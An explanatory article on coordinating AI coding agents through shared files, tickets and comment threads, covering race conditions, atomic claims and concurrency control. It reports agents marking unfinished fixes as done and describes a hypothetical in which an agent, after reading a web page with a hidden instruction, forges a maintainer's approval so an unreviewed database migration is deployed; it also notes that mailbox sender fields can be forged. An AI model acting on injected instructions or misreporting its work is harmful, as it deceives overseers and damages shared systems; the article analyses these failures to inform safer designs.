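# Coordinating AI agents through shared workspaces without authenticated signals

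## How AI agents coordinate through shared files, tickets and comments

AI agents that work on the same project need a way to divide the work and hand it over. They can send one another messages or take orders from a central program, but often they use a simpler method, which is to read and change a store that all of them can reach, such as a code repository, a folder of files, a task list or a comment thread. This store is a shared workspace, and the software that holds it and accepts or refuses changes to it (a file system, a Git server, an issue tracker) is the platform. Problems arise when agents act at the same moment or on information that has changed since they read it, and when they act on messages whose author they cannot verify.

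### Agents, harnesses and the appeal of shared files

A language model by itself only turns text into more text. To turn it into an agent, a programmer wraps it in a harness, an ordinary program that sends the model text, reads the reply, carries out any command in it (such as opening a file or running tests), adds the result to the text and repeats the process. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) compares the source code of eleven such systems and counts everything except the model as harness. The smallest one it found needs about 100 lines of code. The model receives only the text that the harness sends it, so a colleague's comment, a line in a log file and an order from the project's owner all reach it as text.

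Nine of the eleven harnesses can run several agents together, usually by having a parent agent start the others and collect their answers. Hermes, a harness from Nous Research, also has a mode in which separate processes work from a board in a database file and leave structured comments there for one another.

The main advantage of a shared workspace is that it remains after an agent's session ends. An agent keeps track of its job in its context window, the text that the model can take in at one time, and that text disappears with the session. Wang (2026) points out in *Agent Team Work Zone* that a closed terminal or a dropped connection is enough to lose it. In Wang's design, each agent writes its role, decisions and unfinished commitments to files, and a new agent reads them and continues the work. The workspace also needs no extra server, because the project already has a file system and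 usually a repository. The people responsible for the project can open the same files to see what the agents have been doing.

Some teams run almost entirely this way. *Instant Software Factories* (Jiang and Lysenko, 2026) describes a software project that about 30 scheduled agents maintain. GitHub is their only shared board, and no agent or program is in charge. Merged changes rose from 2.2 a day to about 35, but the agents joined over eleven days and their instructions changed 16 times, so the increase cannot be attributed to any one cause. *Agensh* (Zhan, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested up to 1,024 agents that shared one Git server, a chat channel and a log of findings. The agents had six hours to rebuild the document converter pandoc from scratch. One agent passed 33.89% of the tests, 128 passed 50.94%, and 1,024 passed 55.06%.

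Coordination through shared workspaces is older than language models. *CodeCRDT* (Pugachev, 2025) traces it to the tuple spaces and blackboard systems of the 1980s, and to stigmergy, the biological term for coordination through traces left in the environment, such as an ant's scent trail. Agents can also start using a shared workspace without anyone planning it. *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues, 2026) describes how, in July 2026, agents in OpenAI test environments noticed one another's traces in a shared cache of software packages and turned part of it into a message board. Investigators counted roughly 1,200 agents on the board.

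### Sixteen agents and a directory of lock files

Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, published by Anthropic in February 2026, describes an unusually simple version of this approach. Carlini asked 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 to write a C compiler that could compile the Linux kernel. Over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, the agents produced 100,000 lines of code at a cost of just under $20,000. The compiler built Linux for three families of processor.

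The agents shared a repository managed by Git, the version-control system that most programmers use. Each user of a Git repository works on a private copy (a clone), pulls other people's changes into it, and pushes finished changes back to the common one. Carlini's harness ran every agent through the same cycle:

1. The harness starts a fresh container, an isolated environment on the computer, and the agent clones the common repository into it. The agent remembers nothing of earlier sessions. It finds its bearings from the README and progress files that earlier agents wrote.
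2. The agent picks a task and claims it by adding a text file to a directory named `current_tasks/`. The file `parse_if_statement.txt`, for example, means that somebody is working on if-statements. If two agents go for the same task, Git forces the second to choose another, since the common repository accepts only a push that builds on its newest state.
3. The agent works on its own clone.
4. The agent pulls the other agents' changes, merges them with its own, pushes the result and deletes its lock file.
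5. The loop starts a new session in a new container.

The agents had no other way to communicate and no orchestrator. Each agent usually took what Carlini calls the "next most obvious" problem. Anyone can see in the repository's history when agents added and removed locks.

The lock files worked well while the test suite had hundreds of separate failures, because each agent could take a different one. But compiling the Linux kernel was effectively one enormous test, so all the agents hit the same bug, fixed it, and overwrote one another's fixes. The 16 agents got no further than one would have. A lock file stops two agents from taking the same named task, which helps only if tasks with different names involve different work. Carlini kept the locks but changed how he divided the work. A new test script compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC, an established compiler, and only a random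 remainder with the agents' compiler, so that different agents ran into different bugs.

### A task list and mailboxes on disk

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a more elaborate feature called agent teams, which is experimental and off by default. According to Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions*, one session acts as the lead and starts the others, called teammates, each with its own context window. The team's shared state consists of ordinary files in the user's home directory. In *Reverse-Engineering Claude Code Agent Teams*, the developer nwyin examined those files as they stood in an early version of the feature in February 2026 and found no background process involved.

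The task list is a folder, `~/.claude/tasks/{team-name}/`, with one JSON file per task. Each file records the task's number, title, description, owner, status (pending, in progress or completed), and the numbers of the tasks that must come before or after it. A teammate looking for work takes the next task that has no owner and no unfinished prerequisites. Claude Code first locks an empty file in the same folder to prevent two teammates from claiming the same task at once. When a teammate marks a task completed, Claude Code unblocks the tasks that depended on it.

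The mailboxes are files too, one for each agent, at `~/.claude/teams/{team-name}/inboxes/{agent-name}.json`. To send a message, an agent's harness appends an entry to the recipient's file. In the version nwyin examined, an entry has four fields: `from`, `text`, `timestamp` and `read`. In one real entry, `from` was "team-lead" and `text` was an assignment to remove some code from a package.

That `from` field is text like the rest. When Claude Code reads a mailbox, it checks every entry, removes those that do not fit the format and delivers the others. Anthropic describes no check that the agent named in the field wrote the entry. Judging by the design, any program with permission to change files in that folder could add a well-formed message that names "team-lead" as the sender. Claude Code tells the receiving agent that a message came from another Claude session and not from the user, but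 this does not identify which session sent it.

Newer models rely more on the mailboxes. Anthropic's *Tools reference* explains that, from version 2.1.233 on, Claude Code by default no longer gives its most recent models the tools for reading and changing the task list. Agents without those tools coordinate through messages, so they claim tasks by sending a message, presumably without a lock.

### Six kinds of signal

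A signal is anything an agent or a person writes in the workspace for another agent to act on. The systems above use quite different formats, but their signals fall into six kinds.

A **note** passes on something its author found out. When Carlini's agents got stuck on a bug, they often kept a running document of failed approaches. Agensh has separate labels for confirmed facts and failed attempts. A wrong note mostly wastes the reader's time, though Jiang and Lysenko warn that outdated notes can mislead, which matters more when agents have no other memory.

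An agent makes a **claim** to announce that it alone will work on a task or file. The lock file in `current_tasks/` and the owner field of a task in Claude Code are both claims.

A **completion mark** signals that a task is finished, and other agents build on it. In the GitHub project that Jiang and Lysenko studied, 450 issues were marked "fixed". By the seventeenth day, at least 25 of those fixes (5.6%) had turned out to be wrong or partial, but nobody had reopened any of the issues, so an agent reading the board would still have seen all 450 as solved.

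An **instruction** asks an agent to do something, like the assignment in the mailbox.

An **approval** permits something that another agent has proposed. Its value depends on the review that preceded it. In Claude Code, a teammate that has to plan before it acts sends its plan to the lead for approval, and the harness approves the plan in the lead's session as soon as it arrives, without the lead looking at it. (The teammate's later edits and commands still pass through the usual permission prompts.) Human approval can be nearly as automatic. In the GitHub project, one reviewer approved 502 changes without requesting a revision to any of them. Approvals can also lapse. When 32 Agensh agents were rebuilding the PHP interpreter, several of them approved a contribution, but their approval lapsed when another agent found a case in which the contribution failed. The author fixed the fault and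 the others reviewed the contribution again.

A **stop** is a signal for one or more agents to halt. In Claude Code's teams, it is a request that a teammate may refuse with an explanation, and a teammate that accepts still finishes its current tool call. Jiang and Lysenko's setup prompt for new projects, which they have not yet evaluated, has agents check a stop switch before every write. Unlike most other kinds of signal, a stop also matters when it is absent, because an agent that finds none carries on. Somebody who deletes or delays a genuine stop can therefore do as much harm as somebody who forges an approval.

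### Faults, safety and liveness

In the theory of distributed computing, which covers machines that cooperate over unreliable connections, a crash fault is a failure in which a participant stops but never misleads anyone. Carlini saw an agent crash this way when it ran a command that killed every shell process in its container, including the loop that kept the agent running. Any lock file that such an agent had already pushed would stay in place. The obvious remedy is to restart the agent. OpenAI's Symphony, a specification for running coding agents from an issue tracker, provides for restarting agents that crash or stall, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI releases Symphony to automate Codex work through Linear*.

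In a Byzantine fault, a participant may behave in any way, including lying. The definition does not depend on motive. Jiang and Lysenko found no evidence that the agents in their study gamed the process on purpose, yet 25 issues were marked "fixed" when they were not. An agent that only reads the board cannot tell such an honest mistake from a lie. A design that allows only for crashes assumes that whatever an agent wrote before it stopped is true, which is a strong assumption for language models. Not every workspace needs protection against the worst conceivable agent, but anyone who relies on the weaker fault model should know that agents sometimes behave in ways it does not cover.

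A design should provide both safety, which means that nothing wrong ever happens, and liveness, which means that something useful eventually does. In Pugachev's system, where agents claim items on a list of coding tasks, the safety property is "at most one agent per task". The liveness property would be that every task eventually gets done. Either property is easy to satisfy without the other. If no agent may claim anything, two agents will never share a task, but no work will get done. Letting every agent start on everything ensures that someone works on each task, but the agents will overwrite one another's files, as they did with the Linux kernel.

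A safety failure happens at a specific moment, such as when a second agent takes the same task, but no moment quite marks a liveness failure, because somebody might still finish a task however long it has waited. Anthropic lists a small liveness failure among the known limitations of agent teams. Teammates sometimes fail to mark a task completed, which blocks the tasks that depend on it without violating safety, even though the work is already done. Anthropic suggests that a person check whether the work is finished and correct the status by hand, or tell the lead to nudge the teammate.

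### Ticket 17

Suppose three agents, A, B and C, and a human maintainer, M, share a repository. Ticket 17 asks for a database migration, a change to the structure of a live database that is hard to undo once new data has come in. The ticket's comment thread has four lines: "A: claiming this", "B: done", "M: approved, deploy", and "stop", with no name. The letters before the colons are part of the text, typed by whoever posted the line.

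An agent that reads this thread and wonders what to do next has two questions to ask of every line.

| Line | Kind of signal | Is it still true? | Who wrote it? |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| "A: claiming this" | Claim | A may have crashed an hour ago, or given the ticket up without saying so. | C may have written it, by mistake or to keep B away from the ticket. |
| "B: done" | Completion mark | A later change may have undone B's work. | A or C may have written it, in which case B may not have started. |
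| "M: approved, deploy" | Approval and instruction | B may have altered the migration after M looked at it, or another agent may already have deployed it. | Anyone who can post in the thread can type "M:". |
| "stop" | Stop | M may have meant an earlier deployment, or lifted the order since. | The line has no name on it. It may come from M, from an agent, or from a log that an agent pasted in. |

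The second line is also odd, because A claimed the ticket but B reports it done. A may have handed the work over, both may have done it, or B may mean some smaller job that came up along the way. An answer to either question would narrow this down but not settle it, because B didn't specify what it had finished.

Solving the first problem completely would not prevent forged approvals. Suppose every agent always sees the newest state of the thread and no two writes ever collide. C reads a web page with a hidden instruction in it and then posts "M: approved, deploy". Because the thread is up to date, all the agents see the forged line immediately and in the right order, and A deploys a migration that M has never looked at.

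Suppose instead that the platform solves the second problem, so every line in the thread carries proof of its author. M reads the migration on Monday and approves it. On Tuesday, B adds a step that deletes an old column. A verifies that the approval came from M and deploys Tuesday's version. The database loses a column that M never agreed to delete, even though every line in the thread is genuine.

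The same independence appeared in practice, by accident, in the experiments of Abrahamsson and colleagues. Four agents shared a store of named values. The prompt described the store to each agent as its own scratch space, and the entries didn't record who wrote them. Two of the agents were working on unrelated problems about number sequences, and both saved their answer under the name `eighth_term`. The first wrote 52, and five seconds later the second overwrote it with 77. When the first agent read its entry back, it got 77, judged the value incorrect, and submitted 52, which was the right answer.

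If the entry had carried its author's name, the first agent would have known that the 77 was another agent's, but its own 52 would still have been lost. If the store had rejected the second write, the 52 would have survived. But the second agent thought it was using private scratch space, so it could easily have mistaken an unsigned 52 for its own earlier work.

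## Race conditions and atomic claims

A race condition is an error that happens only when agents' reads and writes fall in an unlucky order. The overwritten `eighth_term` was one. If the first agent had read its entry back within five seconds, it would have found its own 52 and noticed nothing wrong. Races are hard to catch by testing because the same agents with the same instructions may succeed ten times and fail on the eleventh.

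### Three races on ticket 17

A **stale read** is information that has changed since an agent read it and before the agent acts on it. In a **lost update**, one agent's write disappears because another agent, working from an older copy, writes over it. In **check-then-act**, an agent checks that some condition holds and then acts as though it still did, with nothing to stop the condition from changing in between. All three can happen on ticket 17, the database migration:

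| Race | 10:00 | 10:04 | 10:10 | Result |
| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Stale read | A reads in the ticket that the new column should be named `mobile`. | M changes the name to `contact_number`. | A commits a migration that creates `mobile`. | The column has the wrong name. |
| Lost update | A and B both open the ticket's description to edit it. | A adds "back up the table first" and saves. | B adds "warn the support team" to the old text and saves. | The instruction to make a backup is gone. |
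| Check-then-act | A and B both see that nobody has claimed the ticket. | A posts "A: claiming this" and starts. | B posts "B: claiming this" and starts. | Two agents write the same migration. |

Every agent in the table acted sensibly on what it had read. Check-then-act is a stale read in which the outdated information is the agent's reason for thinking it may go ahead. Checking a second time does not fix the problem, because the information can also change between the second check and the action.

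*S-Bus* (2026) defines a lost update as a case where two agents read the same version of an item and both commit changes to that version, with no rereading after the first commit. A program can detect this from version numbers alone, so nobody has to judge whether the final text makes sense. Khan (2026), in *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies*, reproduced a silent lost update in deer-flow, an agent application from ByteDance.

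Two agents can race even when they write to different things. Lyu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoAgent*, recorded such a race on a live Kubernetes cluster, a group of machines that run services under common management. A faulty update had left three services on a bad version, and agent A had to find and repair every affected service. Agent B had to prepare a canary, a trial copy of one of those services that would later take a small share of real traffic. A listed the services before the canary existed. At 4.5 seconds, B read the version of the service it had to copy, which was still bad, and at 6.1 seconds it created the canary with that version. At 8.2 seconds, A repaired the three services on its list. Both agents reported success, although the canary was still on the bad version. A's final check listed the canary, but A judged it to be outside its task.

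Lyu and colleagues judge such runs by serialisability, a standard from database theory that requires the result to match what the agents would have produced by working one at a time, in some order. If A had gone first, B would have copied the repaired version, and if B had gone first, A would have found the canary and repaired it too. Neither order leaves a bad canary, so the run was not serialisable. A run with a single stale read can pass this test. In the first row of the table, the outcome is the same as if A had finished the migration before M edited the ticket. M still has a badly named column, but an outsider could not tell whether there was a race or M changed its mind late.

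On ten workloads in which agents contended for the same state, uncoordinated agents passed only 13% of trials.

### Slow thinking and stale information

Programmers have dealt with races for decades. In *Position*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that language models make them much more common. A model thinks for seconds or minutes, while a tool call such as writing a file takes milliseconds. While the model thinks, anything it has read in the workspace can change. They think many failures blamed on poor communication between agents are really races.

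The main example in *Position* has two coding agents, A and B. A reads `utils.py`, which contains a function named `f_A`, and starts planning `main.py`, which will use that function. Before A saves `main.py`, B renames the function to `func_A`, so the saved file uses the old name. In the slides for *Position*, the program stops with an ImportError because `f_A` no longer exists. The agents edited different files, so a rule against editing the same file would not have helped. If the agents had worked in turn, with A first, B would presumably have found the call in `main.py` and renamed it as well.

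The problem is worse because, as Lyu and colleagues point out, whatever an agent reads stays unchanged in its context, and the agent treats it as current at every later step. The agent detects a change only if it rereads the item or receives a notice.

Suppose an agent reads some data that other agents change at random, independent moments, once every 20 minutes on average. If the agent writes w minutes after reading, the chance of at least one change in between is 1 − e^(−w/20).

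| Time between read and write | Chance that the information is stale |
| :- | -: |
| 0.1 seconds | 0.008% |
| 10 seconds | 0.8% |
| 1 minute | 4.9% |
| 10 minutes | 39% |
| 30 minutes | 78% |

An ordinary program might need roughly a tenth of a second to read an item and write to it, while an agent could plausibly take ten minutes to read a ticket, think and produce a change. Adding agents has the same effect as lengthening this window. If five other agents each change the item once every 20 minutes, the risk that it changes during a ten-minute window rises to 92%. The risk also grows with the number of files an agent reads. Agents often search whole repositories, and a change to any of those files makes part of what they have read stale.

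The formula overstates the harm in one way, because many changes don't affect A's plan, such as another agent adding a line to a log that A read. But it probably understates the risk for claims, because agents' choices are far from independent. Agents that finish at about the same time and read the same list tend to choose the same task, much as Carlini's agents each went for the "next most obvious" problem.

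Khan ran a pilot with GPT-4o agents on three workloads and found that 1%, 35% and 100% of writes or sessions were based on stale information, depending on how the work was arranged.

Khan designed the workloads at the two extremes to produce those results, so the figures show how much the arrangement matters but don't measure how common the problem is in practice.

Nobody seems to know how many real failures are races. Yang and colleagues cite a survey that attributes 36.9% of failures to "inter-agent misalignment", which they trace to stale reads and inconsistent state. Khan instead counts this misalignment among failures of reasoning and coordination, and thinks races hardly appear in such surveys because current benchmarks seldom make agents compete for shared state. The available data cannot settle the question because, as Yang and colleagues observe, benchmarks report overall success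 rates, which do not separate races from a lack of skill.

Yang and colleagues argue that conflicts become almost certain as the number of agents grows, however good the model is. The formula gives the same result, provided that the agents keep working on the same items. A faster model shortens the window in which a conflict can occur, but a model that thinks longer to be careful widens it.

The harness can reread the ticket immediately before it writes. In the simple model, this cuts the risk of a collision from 39% to 0.008% per write, but over 10,000 writes there is still a 57% chance of at least one. Eliminating the risk requires an atomic operation, which checks and writes in a single step so that no other write can happen in between.

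### Operations that can pick a winner

If the platform offers only atomic reads and atomic writes, no method can always settle whether A or B gets ticket 17 unless one is prepared to wait for the other. Herlihy proved this in *Wait-Free Synchronization* (1991). The proof requires that both participants name the same winner and that each finishes in a finite number of steps, however slow the other is. The second requirement is reasonable for agents because the other agent may have crashed or may have been reasoning for ten minutes.

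The proof supposes that such a method exists and follows it to the last moment at which either agent could still win. A's next step would settle the matter for A, and B's next step would settle it for B. Those steps can only be reads or writes, which leaves three possibilities:

- **One step is a read.** Say A reads. A read leaves no trace, so B, continuing alone, sees exactly what it would have seen if A had done nothing. B therefore takes the ticket, although A's step was supposed to have settled it for A.
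- **The agents write to different places.** The workspace looks the same whichever agent writes first, so nothing in it shows who won.
- **The agents write to the same place.** If A writes after B, B's text is gone. A, continuing alone, cannot distinguish this from a run in which B never wrote. It has to reach the same decision in both runs, but B should have won one and A the other.

Every case ends in a contradiction, so no such method exists.

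An operation called test-and-set does better. In one step, it marks an item and reports whether it was already marked. If A and B both try it on ticket 17, exactly one finds the ticket unmarked and takes it. The other knows it has lost and, if only two agents are competing, knows who won. If C also tries and loses, it cannot tell whether A or B has the ticket, because the mark looks the same either way. The winner could add its name, but the losers would have to wait for that. Herlihy therefore ranks test-and-set as able to settle a contest between at most two participants. This limit is often harmless for claiming a ticket, because test-and-set still picks a single winner from any number of agents and the losers only need to look for other work. It matters when a loser needs to know who owns the ticket, for example to ask the owner a question.

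Compare-and-swap has no such limit. An agent asks the platform to replace "nobody" with the agent's own name if the field still contains "nobody", and the platform returns the value it found. The first agent gets "nobody" back and wins, and every later agent gets the winner's name. Aspnes describes this top level of the ranking as "First write-like operation wins" in *The Wait-Free Hierarchy*. A version-checked write works the same way but compares a version number instead of the old value.

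### Taking turns with plain reads and writes

If agents are willing to wait, plain reads and writes are enough for mutual exclusion, where at most one agent works on something at a time. Lamport's bakery algorithm, published in 1974, achieves this by having each agent take a number and wait its turn, as customers do in some shops.

Each agent has a file that only it changes and all the others can read. An agent that wants a turn marks its file "choosing", reads everyone's numbers, writes down a number one higher than the highest, and removes the mark. It then goes through the other agents one by one, waiting first while the other agent is choosing and then while that agent holds a lower number. If two agents have picked the same number, a fixed order of names decides which goes first. When the agent has finished its work, it sets its number back to zero. The "choosing" mark keeps an agent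 from overlooking a rival that has read the numbers but not yet written its own.

If an agent crashes while it holds the lowest number, every agent behind it waits forever, so the algorithm remains safe but loses liveness. Lamport assumed that a crashed computer's memory would eventually read as zero, but a file in a shared folder keeps its number until somebody changes it. This is one reason to use claims that expire. The agents also have to read the shared files directly, because a private Git clone shows the files as they were when the agent last pulled.

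### What common platforms offer

| Operation | If two agents try it at once | What it can settle |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Editing a status field with a plain write | Both writes succeed, and the later one replaces the earlier. | Nothing, unless agents wait for one another |
| Creating a directory with `mkdir` | One succeeds and the other gets an error. | One winner, like test-and-set |
| Creating a file on condition that it does not exist | One succeeds and the other gets an error. | One winner, like test-and-set |
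| Pushing to a Git branch without force | The server accepts one push and refuses the other. | Any number of agents, like compare-and-swap |
| Posting a comment and then reading which claim came first | Both comments appear, in some order. | Any number of agents, under strict conditions |

A status field is the most natural place to record a claim but also the weakest, because an agent that sets it to "in progress" gets the same confirmation whether or not another agent did so a second earlier. The claim is sound only if the platform also checks that the task's version has not changed since the agent read it.

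*Parallel subagents*, a set of UT Austin course slides, uses `mkdir` to claim tasks. A script tries to create a directory named after the task, starts the agent if that succeeds, and picks another task if it fails. The common variant `mkdir -p` would not work, because it also succeeds when the directory already exists. After the work, the script moves the directory to a folder for finished tasks. That frees the name, and the atomic `mkdir` only checks whether the name is taken, so an agent with an old list of open tasks could claim the finished task and repeat it.

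To claim a lock file, a program can call `open` with the options `O_CREAT` and `O_EXCL` together, and the call fails if the file already exists. According to Debian's manual, NFS, a system for sharing folders over a network, supports this only from version 3 on and with a Linux kernel of 2.6 or later. Karlosoft's *Manual of OPEN(2)* warns that without that support, lock files contain a race. It recommends creating a file with a unique name and then using the `link` call to give it the lock's name as well. If the program writes the agent's name into the file before linking it, the lock appears with its owner's name already inside, so agents that fail to get the lock can read who holds it.

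A Git push is a compare-and-swap on a whole branch. According to Git's *pack-protocol*, the client sends the server the branch's name and the identifiers of its current commit and the new one. The server updates the branch only if it has not moved. Because this check covers the whole branch, B's claim on ticket 18 can fail if A has just claimed ticket 17. B then has to pull and try again.

An agent can also switch the protection off with the `--force` option, which lets a push replace other agents' commits unless the server's settings forbid it. A milder option, `--force-with-lease`, overwrites the branch only if it is still where the agent expects it to be. But if the agent does not state what it expects, Git uses the clone's own record of the branch. Git's manual warns that a program fetching updates in the background will refresh this record. The check then passes, and the push wipes out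 commits the agent has never looked at.

### The earliest comment wins

A comment thread has no operation for exclusive claims, but agents can agree that the earliest claim wins. Each agent posts its claim, rereads the thread, and starts work only if its own claim comes first. Herlihy analysed an equivalent arrangement, a queue where participants add their names and can read the first entry without removing it. Such a queue lets any number of participants agree on one winner. The thread on ticket 17 does the same only under three conditions.

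The platform has to show every reader the comments in the same fixed order. If it sorted them by the clocks of the agents' own computers, a claim from a slow clock could appear above one that somebody had already acted on. An outdated copy of the page is just as bad, since it may leave out the first claim.

Every agent also has to reread the thread after posting its claim. An agent that starts work without rereading repeats the check-then-act race, because another agent may have posted a claim between its first check and its own post.

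Finally, nobody may edit or delete comments, because the method relies on the first claim staying first. Suppose C posts "looking at the schema" at 9:50, and A claims the ticket at 10:00 and starts work. At 10:05, C changes its old comment to "C: claiming this". The comment keeps its place, so C now has the earliest claim and both agents are working on the ticket. Similarly, if M deletes A's claim while tidying the thread, B may reread the thread, find that its own claim is now the earliest, and start work. An agent that gives up a ticket should therefore say so in a new comment and leave its claim in place.

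### Two identical lock files

Git's check on pushes can fail to stop two agents from claiming the same task when their lock files are identical. Suppose A and B both clone the repository, and each adds a file named `current_tasks/ticket-17.txt` containing the word "claimed". A pushes first. The server refuses B's push because the branch has moved, so B pulls A's changes and merges them with its own. Git reports no conflict because the two files are the same, so B can then push and also treat the ticket as its own.

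Because the two files are identical, Git does not report the conflict that would have told B that A had got there first. When a file is the same on both sides of a merge, Git keeps it, whatever was there before. According to the documentation of Git's `read-tree` command, "it makes no difference" which copy Git takes, since both branches have done the same work. That is sensible for code, but here each file means that its author alone will do the job. The merge succeeds, the server accepts B's second push, and both agents start on the migration.

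The simplest remedy is to put something unique in the lock file. UT Austin's simplified version of Carlini's loop writes the agent's name into it, which works as long as no two agents share a name. A more robust harness would treat a refused push as a sign that another agent may have claimed the task first. Before merging anything, it would fetch the newest state and check whether the lock file already exists.

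A harness could also use a branch as the claim, because Git can create a branch only if no branch of that name exists. But if A has already created `claims/17` and B pushes the same commit to it, Git reports that the branch is up to date, which B could easily mistake for success, so each agent has to push its own commit.

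## Locks, version checks and automatic merging

An atomic claim decides which agent gets ticket 17, but it does not protect the work that follows. While A writes the migration, other agents may change the ticket, the database or the code that A has read. Concurrency control methods keep simultaneous work consistent. An agent can lock what it needs before it starts, the platform can check for changes when the agent writes, or a program can merge whatever the agents wrote.

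Locks, version checks and automatic merging would each have prevented the lost update on ticket 17, where B saved an old copy of the description and erased A's instruction to back up the table.

| Method | What happens to B's edit | What the method guarantees | What it assumes about the agents |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Lock first | B cannot start editing until A has finished. | Nobody else changes a locked item. | They take the lock, hold it briefly and release it. |
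| Check versions | The platform refuses B's save, and B adds its line to the new text. | No accepted write rests on an old version of a checked item. | They can afford to redo work, and the platform knows what they read. |
| Merge | The platform combines both edits. | All copies end up the same, and nobody has to wait. | Their edits make sense together. |

### Twenty agents and one lock

Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, tried both locks and version checks on a large project. Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, published by Cursor in January 2026, describes agents of equal rank that coordinated through a shared file. Each agent checked what the others were doing, claimed a task and updated its status, using a lock so that no two agents took the same task. Twenty agents slowed to the output of two or three because they spent most of their time waiting. Some held the lock too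 long or never released it. Others failed while holding it, tried to take a lock they already had, or changed the file without taking the lock.

The last of these failures can happen only if a lock is advisory, meaning that agents are supposed to respect it but the platform does not enforce it. Lin reported a month later, in a longer account titled *Towards self-driving codebases*, that more prompting did not help.

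A single lock limits a team's output no matter how many agents it has. Suppose each agent needs ten minutes for a round of work and holds the lock for four of them. Only one agent can hold the lock at a time, so the team finishes at most one round every four minutes, which is 2.5 times the output of a single agent. If waiting for the lock was the only limit, Cursor's figures would mean that agents held it for between a third and a half of each round.

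A harness that held the lock only for the tenth of a second it needs to save the file would raise the limit to 6,000 agents. But a lock that short protects only the save, so the information the agent read ten minutes earlier could be out of date by then.

Databases can also protect reads, using two-phase locking. A participant takes a shared lock on each item it reads, so others can read the item but not change it, and an exclusive lock on each item it writes, so others can do neither. After releasing any lock, it may not take another. In the usual strict version, it holds all its locks until it finishes. If every participant follows these rules, the result is serialisable, meaning it is the same as if they had taken turns.

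Locking can cause deadlock, where two agents each wait for a lock that the other holds. Agents are prone to it because they read widely before they write. Lyu and colleagues reran their canary case, in which agent A repairs services while agent B copies one of them, under two-phase locking. A had locked the list of services, including any that might be added, so B could not create its copy. B had locked the service it was copying, so A could not make its repair. After about 16 seconds, the system broke the deadlock by making B start again. The run took 53.1 seconds, compared with 50.2 seconds when the same two agents took turns.

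### Checking at the end

Optimistic concurrency control lets agents work without locks. The system records the version of everything an agent reads (its read set) and keeps the agent's changes in a private buffer. When the agent finishes, the system checks whether anything in the read set has changed. If not, it publishes the agent's changes in the same atomic step. Otherwise the agent must start over. Accepted work therefore has the same result as if the agent had done all of it at the moment of acceptance, which makes the whole run serialisable.

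Checking the whole read set matters because an ordinary version-checked write checks only the item being written. When A named a database column `mobile` based on an outdated ticket, it put the name in a new migration file that nobody else had touched. A version check would have caught the mistake only if it included the ticket.

Version checks also handle crashes better than locks do. An agent that crashes halfway through a change doesn't block the others, and the platform refuses a write only if another one has succeeded, so the group keeps making progress. A particular agent can still be refused many times in a row. *S-Bus*, which describes a server that holds shared text for agents, reports that when 16 agents competed to change one item, the server refused 85.6% of their attempts. If each attempt were independent, an agent would have a 54% chance of succeeding within five tries and would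 need 20 tries for a 95% chance.

Cursor replaced its lock with a version check on the shared file. Lin found this simpler and more robust, but the agents became risk-averse, avoiding difficult tasks and making small, safe changes, so the project went for long periods without progress. Lin blames the lack of hierarchy, which left no agent responsible for the hard problems. The version checks may also have contributed, since a large change takes longer and depends on more files, so a check is more likely to reject it. Cursor doesn't report a trial that would separate the two explanations.

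### Repairing the work instead of repeating it

Lyu and colleagues compared both classical methods with their own method, CoAgent, on the ten workloads where uncoordinated agents had mostly failed. To build these workloads, they took five office tasks and five cluster-repair tasks from existing benchmarks and added a second agent to each, whose work would conflict with the first agent's. They ran each workload ten times under each method.

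| Method | Speed compared with taking turns | Tokens compared with taking turns | Main problem |
| :- | -: | -: | :- |
| Two-phase locking | 1.04× | Higher | 0.81 deadlocks per trial |
| Optimistic control | 0.93× | 1.83× | 0.95 restarts per trial |
| CoAgent | 1.4× | 1.15× | Agents misjudged a notice in 5% of trials |

Optimistic control was slower than no parallelism because a restart discards minutes of a model's reasoning. In the canary case, B lost about 32 seconds of work, and the run took 63.7 seconds.

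CoAgent puts the agents in a fixed order at the start and lets their changes take effect immediately. If an agent changes something that an agent later in the order has already read, the system notifies the later agent, which decides whether the change matters and repairs only the affected part of its work. In the canary case, the system notified B at 15.7 seconds that A had repaired the service. B reread the service, saw that only the canary's version was wrong and corrected it with one command. The run took 32.8 seconds.

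The fixed order is needed because agents that all react to one another may never stop. Suppose one agent must set x to half of y, and another must set y to half of x. Each correction makes the other's result outdated, so they keep halving forever. With a fixed order, only the second agent reacts to the first, and then both are done.

If writes still arrive in the wrong order, CoAgent undoes them and reapplies them in the right order, so every tool needs a way to reverse its effects. Actions that can't be reversed, such as sending an email or making a payment, wait until every earlier agent has finished. This makes the method usable on a live cluster. Optimistic control is hard to use there because it holds changes back until the final check, but an agent debugging a running service has to see what its changes do.

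CoAgent gains its speed by accepting a weaker guarantee. The proof that its results are serialisable relies on agents recognising which changes matter to them and acting only through tools that declare what they read and write. A database's guarantee doesn't depend on such judgement. The test workloads were also designed to contain a conflict, so locks and version checks should do better where conflicts are rare.

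### Knowing what an agent has read

A version check depends on an accurate record of which files an agent has read. *Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents STORM, a system that gets this record from the agents' file editor. A manager agent divides the work, and several "engineer" agents edit the same folder. The editor records the version of each file an engineer opens and rejects a write if any of those files has since changed. It then returns the current text and a list of what is out of date, so the engineer can retry the edit without repeating the whole task. The engineer also gets a short reservation on the file, so that two agents don't keep invalidating each other's work.

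Liu and colleagues tested STORM on 16 Python repositories with most of their code missing. The agents had to write the missing code so that it passed the original tests. The figures are the average share of tests passed per repository.

| Model | STORM | Separate Git working copies | Single agent |
| :- | -: | -: | -: |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 82.5% | 63.8% | 66.4% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 70.5% | 57.4% | 75.3% |
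| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 63.2% | 44.0% | 65.2% |

STORM beat separate working copies with every model. Its advantage over a single agent is less clear. A single agent had the better average with two of the three models, even though the teams had more steps to work with. STORM still passed more tests in total because it did better on the large repositories. With Sonnet, Liu and colleagues also tried telling the engineers to stay out of one another's files, which scored 65.4%. STORM's engineers left comments in the code to explain their edits, so the version check may not explain all of its gains.

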